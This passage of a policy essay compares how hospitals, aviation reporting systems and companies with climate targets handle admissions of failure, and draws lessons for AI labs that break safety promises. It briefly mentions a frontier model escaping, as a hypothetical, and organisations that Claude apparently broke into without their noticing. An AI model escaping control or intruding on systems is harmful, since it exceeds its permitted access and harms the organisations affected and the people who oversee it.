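A later study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), measured four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme against a comparison group that didn't. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes didn't change significantly, and liability trends didn't worsen at any of them. Together the two studies are decent evidence that a hospital can admit errors without paying more, but weaker evidence that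 doing so will save money.

Under Michigan's programme, the hospital paid for the mistakes it found rather than excusing them. But it usually settled in its own name, so individual doctors seldom appeared in the national database of malpractice payments and had less to fear from telling the truth.

The nurse RaDonda Vaught had no such protection. She made a fatal medication error at Vanderbilt, a Tennessee hospital, and reported it to her employer. According to Santa Clara University, Vanderbilt didn't tell state regulators about the error and said the patient had died of natural causes. A court later convicted Vaught of a crime. KFF Health News quoted the founder of a large nursing group, who predicted that nurses would no longer tell the truth about errors. This is only a prediction, but the founder's fear is easy to understand, because Vaught went on trial after reporting her error and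 Vanderbilt did not go on trial for keeping quiet.

Candour still isn't routine in healthcare, despite good evidence that it does organisations little harm. *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) reports that few healthcare organisations have developed highly reliable disclosure programmes after 25 years of effort. The United Kingdom and parts of Australia have made candour a legal duty, which Benjamin and Gallagher think can help but may also encourage box-ticking. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* reports that some hospitals worry that even measuring how well their programmes work could create legal and reputational risks. AI labs may be just as slow to believe that an admission will do them little harm.

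### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

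The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report such near misses. It also recognised that people would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how it works:

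1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened, with their identity on a separate strip of the form.
2. NASA checks for crimes and accidents. It passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. For every other report, NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the sender as proof and keeps no copy. It also deletes any other details that might identify people.
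4. NASA sends urgent warnings to those who can fix the hazard and publishes its wider findings.

The FAA can't use these reports as evidence against the people in them. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove they reported the event within 10 days. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, cases that show a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

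Suppose a suspension would do a pilot 50 units of harm, and the FAA has a 30% chance of learning about a mistake from another source. The expected harm from saying nothing is 15 units. Filing a report takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm, removes the threat of suspension and doesn't make discovery more likely. The pilot therefore does better by reporting whenever the chance of discovery exceeds 2%. In the earlier example of a lab deciding whether to admit a failure, that chance had to exceed 20% even without a promise, because the admission itself harmed the lab.

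### What the volume of reports proves

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received over 2.3 million reports and now usually gets more than 10,000 a month, so people evidently trust it enough to use it. But the total doesn't show how dangerous flying is, because it also depends on how many people fly and how willing they are to report. NASA states in its *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the reports.

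A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. When reports to a separate programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation declined in 2025, the foundation suggested that safety might have improved or fewer employees might be taking part, according to AIN (2025). Reports to NASA's system helped bring about changes, including a 1981 rule that limits distractions in the cockpit, but NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

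Danish pilots used to file safety reports that the press could obtain and prosecutors could use. A law that took effect in August 2001 made the reports confidential, protected the people who filed them from prosecution based on those reports, and made it illegal not to report. Over the next two years, reports of operational problems in flight rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Because Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, the increase can't show which mattered more, though both should have encouraged reporting.

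Honest reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, but the FAA hadn't analysed the danger sufficiently or acted in time. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal.

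### Climate targets that disappeared

An AI lab that breaks a safety promise is more like a company that misses a public climate target than a pilot or nurse who admits a mistake at work. Like the lab, the company made the promise, broke it and decides whether to say so.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) studied 1,041 companies with targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. By the companies' own accounts, 633 met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320, or 31%, stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing the result. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports, for example, that Finnair's 2020 target didn't appear in that year's financial statements, though the airline had set new goals for 2025 and 2045.

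Some companies dropped a target to adopt a more ambitious one. But Jiang and colleagues calculated that 63% of the companies that dropped targets for total emissions would have missed them. The pandemic explains few of the dropped targets, since only 15% of them disappeared in 2020.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether companies were penalized for missing their targets. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that missed them had no significant drop in share price, no more environmental proposals from shareholders, no worse media sentiment and generally no lower environmental ratings, although one ratings agency did mark down companies that had missed easy targets. Yet both media sentiment and ratings had improved when companies first announced their targets.

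This is strong evidence that breaking a public promise doesn't always hurt a company. It also supports the cheap-talk view, especially since companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these companies may have noticed that nobody was checking.

The companies may have avoided a penalty more because few people noticed the failures than because people forgave them. News organisations covered only three of the 88 failures. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies, of which 26 admitted missing the target and 52 did not. All three companies in the news were among the 26. If admitting a failure made no difference to coverage, the chance of that would be about 3%. All three were also large companies, which may explain some of the coverage.

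Headlines mentioned the failure at two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx. From the day before the article to ten days after it, their shares did about 6% and 4% worse than expected, and shareholders at both companies submitted environmental proposals the following year. Two cases can't show that the articles caused any of this. Still, Jiang and colleagues warn that the public may punish companies that are open about a failure more than those that hide it. People fear the same thing after Anthropic's experience with its rewritten policy.

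AI labs get far more scrutiny than most companies with emissions targets. Fortune noticed Google's missing safety report without Google having to admit it. The climate evidence is therefore a better guide to the obscure commitments in a long safety framework, which a lab could drop without many people noticing, than to prominent ones. Among the companies Jiang and colleagues studied, those with more media coverage of their emissions were less likely to let a target disappear.

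Disclosure rules alone did not prevent targets from disappearing. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34% of companies' targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. The countries differ in many other ways, but Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure to succeed may have found it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it.

### Companies that stop talking about their goals

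Some companies keep their climate targets but avoid publicising them, a practice called greenhushing. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed 1,200 large companies with net-zero targets and found that 23% didn't plan to publicise their targets, according to Treasury & Risk (2022). In a later survey of more than 1,400 companies, it found greenhushing in nearly every major sector, although 81% said that communicating about net zero was good for business (Green Lodging News).

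This looks like the silence that Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts when companies fear being accused of greenwashing. Such strong fear is odd, though, because companies that miss their targets seldom receive criticism. Companies may be overestimating the danger, or they may know that prominent companies face more criticism than the average figures show.

*Is greenhushing the new greenwashing* (Gaines, 2025) describes companies that stop mentioning their goals in public but pursue them as hard as before, or harder. Losing some of this publicity may even be an improvement. The NewClimate Institute, which wants stricter standards for climate claims, regards this practice, called greenhushing, as a distraction and welcomes rules that discourage vague or misleading claims. Outsiders would lose little if an AI lab stopped making safety claims it couldn't support, but much more if it stopped publishing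 goals it was still trying to meet, because they could no longer tell whether it had failed.

### Protecting the admission but not the failure

The hospital and aviation programmes give people a reason to be honest about failures without excusing all of them. Companies that miss climate targets have no comparable programme.

| | Who receives the admission | What honesty avoids | What the person or company may still face |
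|---|---|---|---|
| American aviation | NASA, which removes names | A fine or suspension | A finding of violation, and penalties for deliberate acts and crimes |
| Danish aviation | The regulator, which must keep reports confidential | Prosecution based on the report | Prosecution for failing to report |
| Michigan hospitals | The injured patient | Often a lawsuit | Compensation |
| Missed climate targets | The public | Nothing guaranteed | Bad publicity, mainly after an admission |

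The FAA's protection applies to individuals. NASA said in a filing with the US budget office that reports come from individuals and not business entities, though companies can pass on reports their employees have written. Giving an AI company the same immunity would be risky, because it could save money by neglecting a safeguard and then escape the penalty by reporting each failure within 10 days. The company may also have less reason to be careful than a pilot, who could die in a crash, because its mistakes may mostly hurt other people.

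Michigan's approach is more suitable for the company. The lab would still have to repair the damage and compensate anyone it harmed, but it would pay less than if it had hidden the failure. Its employees could have protection closer to a pilot's. An engineer who accidentally leaves a test connected to the internet should be able to say so without losing their job, but an executive who knowingly releases a model without a promised safeguard should not be protected. Some of the most important broken promises would therefore fall outside this protection, because leaders may break them deliberately after long discussion.

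Confidentiality would be harder to arrange for AI labs than in aviation. An anonymous report of a near miss could come from any of thousands of crews, but only a few labs could have had a frontier model escape, and colleagues might recognise the team at once. An independent body could delay publication and combine reports from several labs, but this would also delay the warning to others, and the TWA crash shows how much a delay can matter.

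NASA's system also works partly because the FAA has other ways to learn about violations, such as reports from air traffic controllers. But many AI failures leave evidence only in the lab's own records, so a promise of leniency would do little to encourage admissions unless auditors or employees could reveal the failures anyway.

People harmed by AI may not know they have a claim. A patient usually knows when an operation has gone wrong and can sue, which gives the hospital a reason to make an early offer, whereas most of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed. A duty to notify victims would deal with cases like these, but it wouldn't help when a safeguard against biological weapons has failed and nobody has yet exploited the gap. A confidential system for reporting near misses would be more useful in that case. If an AI model caused a catastrophe, no compensation could repair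 the harm, so leniency afterwards can't replace requirements that apply beforehand.

Someone would also have to read the reports and have the power to act on them, and the collision in Washington shows that this does not always happen. California's emergency office already receives reports of critical AI incidents, but the number of reports will be little evidence of whether anyone has fixed the problems.

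No agency can stop the public from criticising a lab that admits a failure, but it may be possible to make silence equally conspicuous. Jiang and colleagues suggest fixed dates for announcing climate results, like those for company earnings, so that journalists know when to look. Lu told Trellis that financial reporting also depends on agreed standards, legal enforcement and independent experts who discuss the results. A similar rule for AI labs could require them all to report on the same day what happened to every safety goal they had announced, including those they had dropped. Anthropic already does much of this voluntarily by listing its previous goals, but a common deadline would make it easier to notice when a lab had quietly stopped mentioning a goal.
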